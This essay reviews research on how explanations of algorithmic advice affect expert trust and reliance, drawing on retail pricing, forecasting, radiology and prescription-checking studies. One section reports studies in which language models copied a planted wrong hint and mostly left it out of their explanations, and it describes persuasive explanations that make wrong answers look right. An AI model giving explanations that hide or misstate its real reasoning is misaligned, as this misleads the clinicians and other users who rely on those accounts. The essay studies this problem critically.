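Familiarity may also have mattered. Tapestry was replacing the simple rule with the new model at the time, according to Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. Allocators had therefore had a chance to see the old rule fail, and people tend to trust an algorithm less after seeing it err. The allocators may also have guessed from the replacement that the company was unhappy with the old rule.

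Allocators' colleagues also helped to build the opaque model. If they had helped to build the simple rule instead, allocators might have been less likely to overrule it. A cleaner experiment would vary the type of model and who built it independently. It would also include a group that saw the machine-learning model's recommendations with an explanation, since Tapestry's allocators only saw them without one. The Tapestry experiment is much more useful to a company choosing between a simple algorithm and an opaque one than to a company deciding whether to add explanations to an algorithm it already uses.

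Transparent models don't always provoke rejection. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* compares the decisions people made using an opaque model with those they made using interpretable ones, accounting for their prior beliefs. Interpretable models could lead people to rely on the advice more than the available information justified, and the degree of overreliance varied between models.

### Price recommendations at Zara

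Many managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, also overrode an algorithm, but additional information made some of them follow it more. One manager per country, helped by a small committee, sets prices for Zara's end-of-season clearance sales, which last ten to twelve weeks. The prices are usually set every week. In a 2008 pilot, a system that recommended markdowns raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. After Zara rolled it out in 2010, managers overrode it, sometimes more than half the time, according to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*. They cut prices when the system advised holding them, or cut them further than it advised.

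Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, used data from seven of these sales to find out why. Before the system arrived, managers had watched how long their stock would last and cut prices to clear it. The system recommended prices to maximize revenue over the whole sale, which can mean holding a price and selling more slowly at first, but the managers kept to their old habit. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that the stock would take to sell out went with a 2.3% increase in the probability of deviating from the recommendation, and with deviations that were 10.8% larger. Managers of Zara's own stores also deviated more when they had more prices to set, whereas franchise managers, who run stores that Zara doesn't own, showed a weak tendency to leave more of the work to the system.

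The managers could reject the advice without an explanation to find fault with, because their own method gave a different answer. This is a problem for the claim that opaque advice is safer from rejection, since people can ignore such advice as easily as follow it.

Over the next three years, Zara made two changes to what managers saw on the screen. It first displayed the revenue measure that the system was designed to maximise, so that managers could see how their decisions performed. This had no significant effect on how often they followed the recommendations. Zara then added a reference point, because managers can't judge how well they are doing from a revenue figure alone. With both changes in place, the share of recommendations that franchises followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%, so they still overrode more than four in ten.

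The rise is evidence against a general rule that more information leads to more rejection. But Zara did not explain any particular price to managers. It showed them the system's goal and how well they were meeting it, which may be why it met so little resistance. An allocator at Tapestry could dispute the arithmetic of a three-week average, but a manager at Zara had little reason to dispute revenue as a goal, since the company already wanted it from her.

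This evidence has the usual weaknesses of data from a change made inside a working company. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how much different groups changed over the same period, so that a trend common to all of them isn't mistaken for an effect. But something else that mainly affected franchises could still have contributed. And because the reference point was introduced in addition to the revenue measure, nobody knows whether it would have worked alone.

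### Algorithms that seem too simple

Laboratory experiments can give people identical advice with and without an explanation. In *Keep It Mystic*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants made forecasts with advice from an algorithm that was simple but optimal for the task. Participants who learned how the algorithm worked understood it better than those who did not, but they valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts.

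This is a very clear case of disappointment. The algorithm was optimal, so participants had no flaw to discover in its method, and learning how it worked could only mislead them about how good it was. They seem to have assumed that good advice must come from a complicated procedure.

In *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) ran experiments that kept the advice the same but varied how complex the algorithm was and how much of it people could see. People who thought the algorithm too simple for the job used its advice much less than those who thought its complexity about right, while those who thought it too complex used it about as much. A company therefore takes quite a large risk in revealing a method if its staff will find it trivial, but little risk if they will find it hard to follow.

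The three-week average at Tapestry seems likely to suffer from this. Some allocators may have rejected it because it seemed crude, and found specific faults only afterwards. But these experiments used laboratory participants, not professional planners. A planner with twenty years' experience may be more offended by a trivial rule than they were, or she may have learned that simple forecasts are often hard to beat.

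### Orders for bread

In an online experiment in 2022, Altintas and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation. Participants ran an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order before they knew the demand. Leftover loaves wasted money, and running out meant lost sales. Some participants faced steady demand of 450 to 550 loaves a day, while others faced anything from 50 to 950, and neither group was told the range.

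In thirty of the rounds, participants first chose an order themselves, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and decided which of the two to use. One group saw only the recommendation and some general information about AI. A second group also read why the algorithm made its recommendations, a third read how it calculated them, step by step, and a fourth read both. A fifth group had no explanation but saw the algorithm's running profits beside their own. The trust scores come from the end of the experiment and average over both kinds of demand.

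| What participants saw | Followed advice, steady demand | Followed advice, variable demand | Stated trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 40.1% | 50.1% | 4.09 |
| Why it was made | 41.7% | 50.8% | 4.19 |
| How it was calculated | 29.9% | 46.1% | 3.93 |
| Why and how | 33.5% | 37.8% | 4.33 |
| Running profits | 41.2% | 54.8% | 4.84 |

Reading why the algorithm made its recommendations had almost no effect on whether people followed them, but reading how it calculated them seems to have made people less likely to do so. Across both kinds of demand, the group that read both explanations followed 35.7% of the recommendations, compared with 45.2% in the group that saw only the recommendation. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.015). The drop was smaller in the group that read only about the calculation, and fell just short of statistical significance.

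Altintas and colleagues suggest that people who know an algorithm's steps can work out the recommendation themselves, and then start to believe they can improve on it. They call this computational overconfidence and regard the Tapestry interviews as further evidence of it. Their evidence for the mechanism comes from participants' own comments, which are suggestive but not conclusive. The belief was mistaken in most cases, since only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm.

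Rejecting the algorithm's recommendations reduced earnings more when demand was variable. If participants had always followed the algorithm, they would have earned about 27% more under variable demand but only 3% more under steady demand. The explanation of the calculation lowered reliance by ten percentage points under steady demand and by four under variable demand, while the two explanations together had a larger effect under variable demand than under steady demand. These differences are too uncertain to show that explanations do more harm in unpredictable conditions, although DeStefano and colleagues limit their conclusion to decisions that people perceive as highly uncertain.

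The table also shows stated trust and reliance changing in opposite directions. People who read both explanations followed the advice least, yet their trust score was slightly above that of people who saw no explanation. Variable demand lowered average trust from 4.82 to 3.82, but people followed the advice more often.

Seeing the running profits raised trust and did not reduce reliance, so it looks like the safest thing to show people. But that group took part four months after the others, so the comparison is not perfectly fair. The participants were crowd workers with college degrees, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earned $4.90 on average. None was a professional buyer, and most had probably never ordered stock for a shop. If reading a few steps was enough to make them overconfident, real experience might do so more easily. But it might also give a buyer a better idea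 of when she can beat a formula.

### Job applicants and missed errors

If explanations make people scrutinise advice, they should be especially helpful for spotting wrong advice. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested this in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (2026) with 218 people recruited online in 2022. Participants read the CVs of six applicants for an insurance and finance clerk job, saw a suitability score from 0 to 100% for each applicant, and gave their own rating. Three scores were accurate, judged against the ratings of six graduate students in occupational psychology. The other three were 40% too low.

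Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how work experience, type of education, final grade, Microsoft Office skills and English had affected the score. When a score was inaccurate, the bars were wrong in the same direction. One applicant had above-average grades, fluent English and expert knowledge of Office, yet the chart showed that the grade had strongly lowered the score and that English had lowered it too. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV on the same page could have seen that something was wrong.

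Hunsicker and colleagues expected the charts to work through what they call expectation violation, or getting an unexpected result. A reader who saw fluent English counted as a weakness would be surprised and therefore doubt the score. The results partly supported this. Inaccurate scores surprised people more than accurate ones (3.36 against 2.74 on a five-point scale), and greater surprise was associated with less trust and larger corrections. Participants' own ratings differed from the accurate scores by an average of 14.7 points and from the inaccurate ones by 26.9.

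But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, even though the charts gave them good grounds to object. For accurate scores, the charts made little difference. The charts also made people feel they understood the algorithm better, raising that rating from 2.58 to 3.04 out of five.

The finding about inaccurate scores came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Only 88 of the 218 participants had any experience selecting applicants, and 43 were psychology students. The main results held when Hunsicker and colleagues took recruiting experience into account, and they found no sign that experienced participants reacted differently to the charts. However, a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

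One possible reason for the contrast with the bread shop is that the two experiments explained different things. Participants in the bread experiment, like those in the forecasting experiments, learned the algorithm's method. Once people know a method, they can apply it themselves, compare it with their own or decide that it is beneath them. The bar charts gave reasons for a single score, and people had to check the CV again to find fault with those reasons, which many probably didn't bother to do. This is only a conjecture, since the tasks differed in other ways too, but it would explain why revealing an algorithm's method made people reject advice while charts with plain errors did not. Fluent written reasons from a current language model might be even harder to doubt, and Hunsicker and colleagues warn that such models are very good at making explanations sound plausible.

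### When rejecting advice is a mistake

Supporters of explanations reply that rejecting a recommendation is a fault only if the recommendation was better than the expert's own judgement. A planner who cuts the recommended order for a store that is about to close is doing her job, even though she lowers the acceptance rate. If an explanation helped her notice the problem, the lower rate counts in the explanation's favour.

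The reply is a good objection to treating acceptance as a goal in itself. It is weaker against the retail evidence, because the advice there was mostly good. At Tapestry, overruling the simple rule led to emptier shelves and lower revenue. According to IESE Insight, Zara managers who deviated from the advice more often earned less, though a struggling market might lead a manager both to cut prices more deeply and to earn less. In the bread shop, more than nine in ten participants earned less than the algorithm.

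To test whether experts' overrides help, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues worked with Zalando, the European online fashion retailer, on field experiments that blocked human interventions in its algorithms' decisions. On average, blocking them significantly increased profits. Interventions did the most harm on products where the researchers had predicted the worst results from intervening, and less where they had predicted better results. After the first experiment, they concluded that a company should block interventions on products where it expects its algorithms to do particularly well and let people intervene on the rest. They then ran a second experiment on 650,000 products in eight countries to learn more about how the harm varied between products.

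## The case that explanations should help experts tell good advice from bad

A company that stops its employees from overriding recommendations loses the good overrides along with the bad. On the third view, explanations could let it keep the good ones. An expert who can see the reasons for a recommendation should follow it when the reasons are sound and override it when they aren't. Supporters of this view want her trust to match the quality of each recommendation, not to rise or fall overall. They would consider an explanation a failure if it made a doctor more willing to accept a wrong diagnosis, even if she liked the explanation.

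Rosenbacke and colleagues come close to this position in their review, where they point out that greater trust is not a benefit in itself because AI recommendations can be wrong. If the position is right, experts who see explanations should follow more of the correct recommendations and fewer of the incorrect ones, which is a stricter prediction than those of rival views.

### What reasons can reveal about a recommendation

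In an invented example, a hospital's program gives the right diagnosis in 80 of every 100 cases. A doctor reads the program's reasons each time and judges whether they are sound. She finds them sound in 90% of the cases where the diagnosis is right and in 60% of the cases where it is wrong, since a wrong diagnosis can come with plausible reasons.

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong | Total | Share right |
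|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons seem sound | 72 | 12 | 84 | 86% |
| Reasons seem unsound | 8 | 8 | 16 | 50% |
| All cases | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |

Before she reads the reasons, the doctor should be 80% confident in the diagnosis. If they seem sound, she should be 86% confident, because 72 of the 84 diagnoses with sound reasons are right. If they seem unsound, her confidence should drop to 50%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same answers. For sound reasons it is:

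(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.857

Her confidence falls by 30 points when the reasons are unsound and rises by only 6 when they are sound, because she mostly expected them to be sound. But unsound reasons are much rarer, so the changes cancel out and her average confidence over all 100 cases is still 80%.

The explanations are useful here only because the doctor reacts differently to those for right and wrong diagnoses. If she found the reasons sound in 90% of the wrong cases too, she should stay 80% confident whatever she thought of them.

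### Why trust should not rise on average

The cancelling out doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* states the general rule that someone who revises her beliefs consistently cannot expect new information to move them in a particular direction. If the doctor knew that reading the reasons would make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident.

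So when explanations do raise experts' average trust, there must be another cause. The experts may have underestimated the program to begin with. Suppose it is right 95% of the time, but a doctor assumes 80%. She will find its reasons sound more often than she expected, and her average confidence will rise to about 82%. That is a small improvement, because her confidence is now closer to the program's true accuracy.

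The other possibility is that the reasons merely persuade the doctor. Suppose the program is right 80% of the time, as she believes, but it writes so fluently that she finds its reasons sound in 90% of the cases where it is wrong. She assumes this happens in only 60% of them. Her average confidence again rises to about 82%, but the reasons don't help her tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, and she is too confident in every diagnosis whose reasons she likes. A trust questionnaire would give almost the same result in both situations. To tell them apart, researchers have to check whether trust is higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones.

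*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that an uninformative cue swayed lay participants. They judged the prices of used cars with advice from a program that combined photographs with technical specifications, and some also saw what the program concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the program was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. Participants who could see that the sources agreed still followed the advice more often, while seeing them disagree made no difference. Sources that agree are usually more reliable in everyday life, so the participants' assumption was reasonable, but it was false for these cars.

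The rule about averages applies to beliefs, not actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow show in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a prosecutor can choose evidence so as to make a conviction more likely, even if the judge is perfectly rational. Explanations could have the same effect in the hospital. Suppose a cautious doctor acts on a diagnosis only if she is at least 90% sure of it. Without explanations, she would never act on this program's advice, because it is right only 80% of the time. If the explanations convinced her in all 80 right cases and in 8 of the 20 wrong ones, she would be 91% sure whenever she was convinced, and she would act on 88 recommendations in every 100. Her average confidence would still be 80%. A change in reliance therefore does not by itself show that anyone has reasoned badly.

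*Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends this analysis to people who start with different beliefs, as the seller of a medical program and a sceptical doctor probably would.

### When it pays to act on bad reasons

Return to the first doctor, who finds 16 of the 100 explanations unsound. Suppose she sets the program's advice aside in those cases and makes her own diagnosis, which is right 60% of the time. She gets 72 cases right by following the program and 9.6 by relying on herself, for an accuracy of 81.6%. Following every recommendation would have given her 80%. (Some of her own diagnoses will match the program's. If she insisted on a different answer every time, she could be right in at most half of these cases, because the program is right in the other half.)

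If the program is right 95% of the time and nothing else changes, she finds the reasons unsound in 11.5 cases out of 100, but the program's diagnosis is right in 9.5 of those. Setting the diagnosis aside in those 11.5 cases lowers her accuracy from 95% to 92.4%. With the other numbers unchanged, this habit improves her accuracy only if the program is right less than about 86% of the time.

This result is a problem for the third view. An expert may correctly notice that an explanation is poor and still do harm by rejecting advice that is better than her own judgement. As algorithms improve, she needs stronger grounds for overriding them. She also needs to know roughly how accurate the program is, and she can't get that from the explanation of a single case.

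A program normally produces its explanation from the facts of the case and its own prediction. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that a perfect reasoner who already had those facts would gain nothing from the explanation, because it only rearranges information she has. If explanations help real doctors, it must be because doctors don't fully use the information in an X-ray or a set of notes.

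That lets us calculate the most that any explanation could achieve. Guo and colleagues imagine a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. She scores 1 if the biopsy finds disease, 0 if it was unnecessary and 0.5 if she doesn't order one. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate that using the patient's information perfectly would raise her average score by 0.12, or roughly a quarter, compared with treating every patient alike. They then tested four kinds of explanation. On their own, similar past cases conveyed more than lists or maps of influential features, but all four kinds fell far short of the maximum. A physician who read only the explanation would therefore miss most of what she needed, so an explanation has to help her read the X-ray itself.

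### Heat maps in a factory and in radiology

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested the third view's prediction on two groups of professionals. For the first experiment, in 2021, they had 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspect images of 200 circuit boards for missing, wrong or faulty components. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a program's quality score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw a similar score, and some also saw a heat map.

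| | Right advice followed, score only | Right advice followed, with heat map | Wrong advice followed, score only | Wrong advice followed, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 93.5% | 98.6% | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Radiologists | 72.4% | 82.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

The factory workers behaved as the third view predicts. With heat maps, they followed more of the right advice and much less of the wrong advice, and their accuracy (averaged over faultless and defective boards) rose from 88.6% to 96.3%. Nearly three-quarters of them did better than the program alone. They took no longer with the heat maps, at about five seconds a board.

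The radiologists improved too, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but for a different reason. Without heat maps they rejected more than a quarter of the program's right answers, and with the maps they rejected fewer. They did not get better at catching its mistakes and may have got slightly worse, as the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 42.3% to 49.2%. Judging by its accuracy figures, though, the program was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, so that rise may be chance. It was also wrong on only five of the 200 boards, so the impressive factory result depends on how well workers spotted those five errors.

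The two tasks differ in how easily a person can check what the heat map highlights. A worker who sees a bright patch can look at the same spot on the faultless board and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist who sees a bright patch on a lung still has to decide whether the shadow under it is a lesion, which is the difficult part. Research reviewed in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* fits this interpretation, since it finds that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim themselves than on whether they receive an explanation.

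Heat maps have also done little for other doctors who read scans. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was small enough to be due to chance.

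### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Written explanations might be a fairer test than heat maps because they can give reasons. Spitzer and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought explanations help physicians notice and correct a language model's errors. In the experiment with the eye-tumour case, radiologists who read such explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked unaided, 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw lists of five possible diagnoses, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw short answers.

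These are large gains, but they don't show that the radiologists caught more errors. Spitzer and colleagues also counted how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's, or its first choice when it gave a list. They broke these counts down by whether the model's diagnosis and the reasons for it were correct.

| Output from GPT-4 | Right diagnosis, correct reasons | Right diagnosis, flawed reasons | Wrong diagnosis, correct reasons | Wrong diagnosis, flawed reasons |
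|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

If radiologists had used the step-by-step reasons to catch errors, they should have followed fewer wrong diagnoses than the group with short answers. But when the reasons were also flawed, the two groups followed almost the same share, 30.4% and 30.6%. The group with lists followed 80.0%. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so a doctor stops thinking of others. The result is a good argument against such lists, but it doesn't show that step-by-step reasons protect doctors from wrong diagnoses.

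The results for correct diagnoses with flawed reasons also fit the claim poorly. Radiologists who were judging the advice by its reasons should have followed these diagnoses less often than ones with correct reasons, but the chain-of-thought group followed them slightly more often (94.0% of the time). Perhaps the radiologists recognised the disease from the scan and paid little attention to the reasons, which would be sensible but would mean that the reasons weren't what helped them.

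Better advice probably explains part of the lead over short answers, because the lead was no longer significant in cases where every version of the output was equally right or equally wrong. But that comparison can't settle whether the explanations expose errors. The group with lists was right 95.8% of the time in those cases, even though it followed most of the wrong diagnoses it saw overall, so very few of the cases can have involved a wrong diagnosis.

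GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups. The radiologists would have been more accurate on average if they had deferred to it more, even without looking at its reasons, as with the hypothetical program that is right 95% of the time.

### Advice from deliberately biased models

A harder test is to give experts advice that is wrong for a reason they can see. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial of this kind by Sarah Jabbour, Jenna Wiens and colleagues. The researchers gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases and chest X-rays of patients who were struggling to breathe. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

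The advice came from an ordinary model in some cases and from a model that the researchers had trained to be biased in others. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. With a biased model, the map might highlight low-density bones, which are common in old age and unrelated to pneumonia. Clinicians who understood the map therefore had good reason to ignore the advice.

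Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps therefore seem to have prevented about a fifth of the loss, but the data are also compatible with their preventing more than half of it or making it slightly worse.

Jabbour's own account of the result is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. In the pneumonia example, the clinician would have to notice that the bright areas of the heat map were bones, realise that the bones looked old, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. A written statement that the model had relied on the patient's age would have been much easier to reject, so this trial is stronger evidence against heat maps than against explanations in general.

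### Checking prescriptions for chemotherapy

In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023) used explanations that were easier to read. Their 41 participants were physicians and pharmacists who often worked with decision-support systems. Lu's *Clinical decision support* briefly describes the task. Participants had to confirm or reject prescriptions in a mock-up of a familiar web-based tool. Clicking on a prescription brought up the patient's profile, an AI's recommendation to accept or reject the prescription, and an explanation.

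Some of the recommendations were wrong. The study compared unexplained recommendations with ones with a local explanation, a global explanation, similar cases or a counterfactual. Each participant saw every kind, so differences between people can't account for the results.

Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the participants in Naiseh and colleagues' study were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but were no better at identifying the wrong ones. The participants found similar cases and counterfactuals easier to understand than the other kinds of explanation, but this didn't lead them to see the AI as more competent. With 41 people, Naiseh and colleagues could easily have missed a small improvement in spotting errors. Still, radiologists given heat maps also became more willing to accept advice and no better at catching mistakes.

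An earlier study by the same team suggests why. Some prescribers skipped the explanations because they weren't interested, were in a hurry or thought them redundant. Others misunderstood them, or read them only for support for what they already believed. None of these prescribers was using the explanations to test the advice, as the doctor in the hospital example always does. A prescriber who skips half the explanations has to judge those recommendations without them, and one who looks only for support will tend to find the reasons sound when she already shares the program's mistake.

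### Good reasons for wrong answers

Explanations can help even a careful expert tell good advice from bad only if wrong advice tends to come with worse explanations. A language model can weaken that connection because, when asked to justify a diagnosis, it can usually build a fluent argument from the findings that fit, whether or not the diagnosis is right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites work from 2025 that uses the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make wrong answers look right.

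An explanation that faithfully reports a model's reasoning gives the reader a chance to spot a bad inference, but an unfaithful one can replace that inference with a respectable argument. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested the faithfulness of explanations from three leading models of 2025: GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams and added a hint that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option between 74% and 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases.

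In a hospital, the hint might be a colleague's mistaken guess in a referral letter. The doctor would read a medical argument for the guess without being able to tell that the model had copied it from the letter. She might even take the model's answer as independent confirmation of the guess.

Later results are more mixed. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave similar hints to twelve models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions on academic and scientific subjects. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. According to Young, researchers in 2025 had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. But a keyword search found such acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes and only 28.6% of their final answers, which a busy doctor is much more likely to read.

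Other researchers test faithfulness by deleting the evidence that a model cites. If the answer stays the same, that evidence may not have mattered. Afolabi and colleagues removed the passage behind one reasoning step at a time, and the answer changed in only about 10% of cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six models, most of them fairly small, on 150 questions. In one question about a newborn, GPT-4o-mini cited both her unusual facial features and her heart defect. Its answer stayed the same without the facial features but changed without the heart defect. Overall, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

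These percentages probably exaggerate the problem. If five findings point to pneumonia, a good doctor will still diagnose it when any one of them is missing, even though all five are real reasons. Right answers may also have more evidence behind them, which would explain why cited concepts in the same study were necessary less often for right answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that the models reach many right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Either way, a doctor can't assume that an answer is right just because the model depended on the reasons it gave.

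*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) is more favourable to the third view. It compared the diagnoses and reasoning of ten models with those of an expert panel, over 3,033 combinations of case and model. The scores for diagnosis and reasoning had a correlation of 0.85, so worse diagnoses tended to come with worse reasoning. However, the scoring relied on the panel's own reasoning for each case. A model that argued well for the wrong disease would score badly because it differed from the panel, but a doctor on the ward would not have the panel's reasoning for comparison.

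Explanations should be judged by whether they help people tell good advice from bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate on average. Fewer people outperformed the AI when the explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent. DHInsights, a health-technology site, reports an experiment in which wrong diagnoses reduced participants' accuracy by 21.1% with a written explanation and by 14.6% without one.

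The most encouraging result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answers scored 48.5%, and people who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%. Of the forms of help the study compared, explanations led people to agree with right answers most often and to recover from wrong ones most often.

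The third view predicts this result, and the task may explain it. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, much as the picture of a faultless board gave the factory workers what they needed. A doctor checking a model's account of a scan often has to rely on her own uncertain reading of the same scan. Even with the whole argument in front of them, people who saw the explanations failed to recover from more than half of the model's wrong answers.

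## Does trust rise on average, and does behaviour follow?

The three views disagree about whether explanations raise trust on average, lower it or leave it roughly unchanged. Individual experiments have found all three results, so the best evidence on the average effect comes from reviews that combine many studies.

### Ninety studies of explainability and trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, selected from 1,305 search results. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That correlation accounts for just under 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call it "moderate" in their summary and "weak" in their results. "Weak" is more accurate, because moderate correlations start at 0.3 on the scale they cite.

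The results also vary a lot between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences and the rest is chance. They therefore prefer a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation differs from one study to the next and estimates the average. The 95% interval for that average is narrow, from 0.174 to 0.218, but their estimate of how much the true correlations differ implies that most of them lie between about 0 and 0.4. A hospital that adds explanations to its software could therefore see almost no correlation or one about twice the average.

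Even so, a positive average is evidence that explainable systems don't usually get lower trust ratings, but much weaker evidence that adding an explanation raises trust. In an experiment that randomly assigns who sees explanations, a difference in trust between the groups is probably due to the explanations. In a survey, the same person rates both explainability and trust, and like the Taiwanese physicians, she may find a system explainable because she already likes it. Of the 90 studies, 60 measured trust with questionnaires and 30 with interviews or observation, and their topics ranged from interface design to data governance. Atf and Lewis give no separate figure for experiments that compared the same system with and without explanations.

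A survey can find a strong link between perceived transparency and trust even when giving the same people explanations barely changes their trust. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 online participants to judge whether cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from a program. About half of the participants also saw a chart of the features behind each piece of advice. Everyone then rated how transparent the program was and how much they trusted its competence. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.77. The correlation between seeing the charts and trusting the program's competence was only 0.10, or about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, which could easily be due to chance.

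### What the clinician studies add

Rosenbacke and colleagues address the question about experts more directly, because they included only studies in which the evaluators were practising clinicians. They screened 778 articles and kept ten. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation.

| Reported effect on trust | Number of clinicians in each study |
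|---|---|
| Increase | 10, 31, 86, 295, and one study that gave no number |
| No effect | 2, 13, 223 |
| Increase or decrease | 24, 41 |

The count of five, three and two modestly favours explanations, but it gives a study of two physicians the same weight as one of 295. The studies with two and thirteen participants could have detected only a huge effect, so their findings of "no effect" are very weak evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe one of the three null results as inconclusive. The study with thirteen participants also used radiologists' confidence as a stand-in for trust. Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment, which found no effect among 223 physicians, deserves much more weight.

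The five positive results have a different weakness because they all rest on surveys or on clinicians' own accounts of their trust. Liu and colleagues' study, by far the largest, reports a correlation of the kind that the car experiment casts doubt on. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten studies and noted that few reported whether the explanations were valid. Wrong explanations may therefore have raised clinicians' trust in some systems.

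The review is also getting old, since Rosenbacke and colleagues ran their search on 23 March 2023, before researchers had done much to test the written reasons that language models now produce. The melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues, which the review does not include, found that average trust scores rose by about 3.5%. Together, the clinician studies suggest that explanations raise stated trust slightly more often than they lower it, and often leave it unchanged.

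### Trusting and following

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who trust a system more follow it more often. In the study, 208 crowd workers saw a language model's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage showing how certain the model was. Everyone could open the two documents the model had used as evidence.

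The explanations had no detectable effect on trust or reliance. People used 57.8% of the verdicts when they read reasons for them, 51.8% when they read about the uncertainty and 54.2% when they read neither, but differences of that size could be chance. They rated the reasons for the verdict as more useful than the bare percentage. The model, Qwen2.5, was mid-sized, and newer models have long surpassed it, but its explanations read smoothly enough after the researchers lightly edited them.

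Between individuals, however, people who trusted the system more also used its verdicts more often (correlation 0.43). (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same figure, apparently from the same experiment, so the result should be counted only once.) They also more often said they had used the explanations (0.26), and they used the documents less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

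There are two reasons to treat the 0.43 correlation with caution. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the last claim, so they may have trusted the system because they had agreed with it. Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations between trust and reliance within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Three groups with such similar averages can't all have negative correlations and still produce a clearly positive one when combined, so one set of figures probably has the wrong sign. Participants' written comments fit the positive figure better, but its size remains in some doubt.

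The explanations did change one behaviour. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some participants evidently read the explanation instead of the evidence. That may be a reasonable way to save time when the explanation is a fair summary, but it is a worrying habit in a radiologist, whose main contribution is to look at the scan herself.

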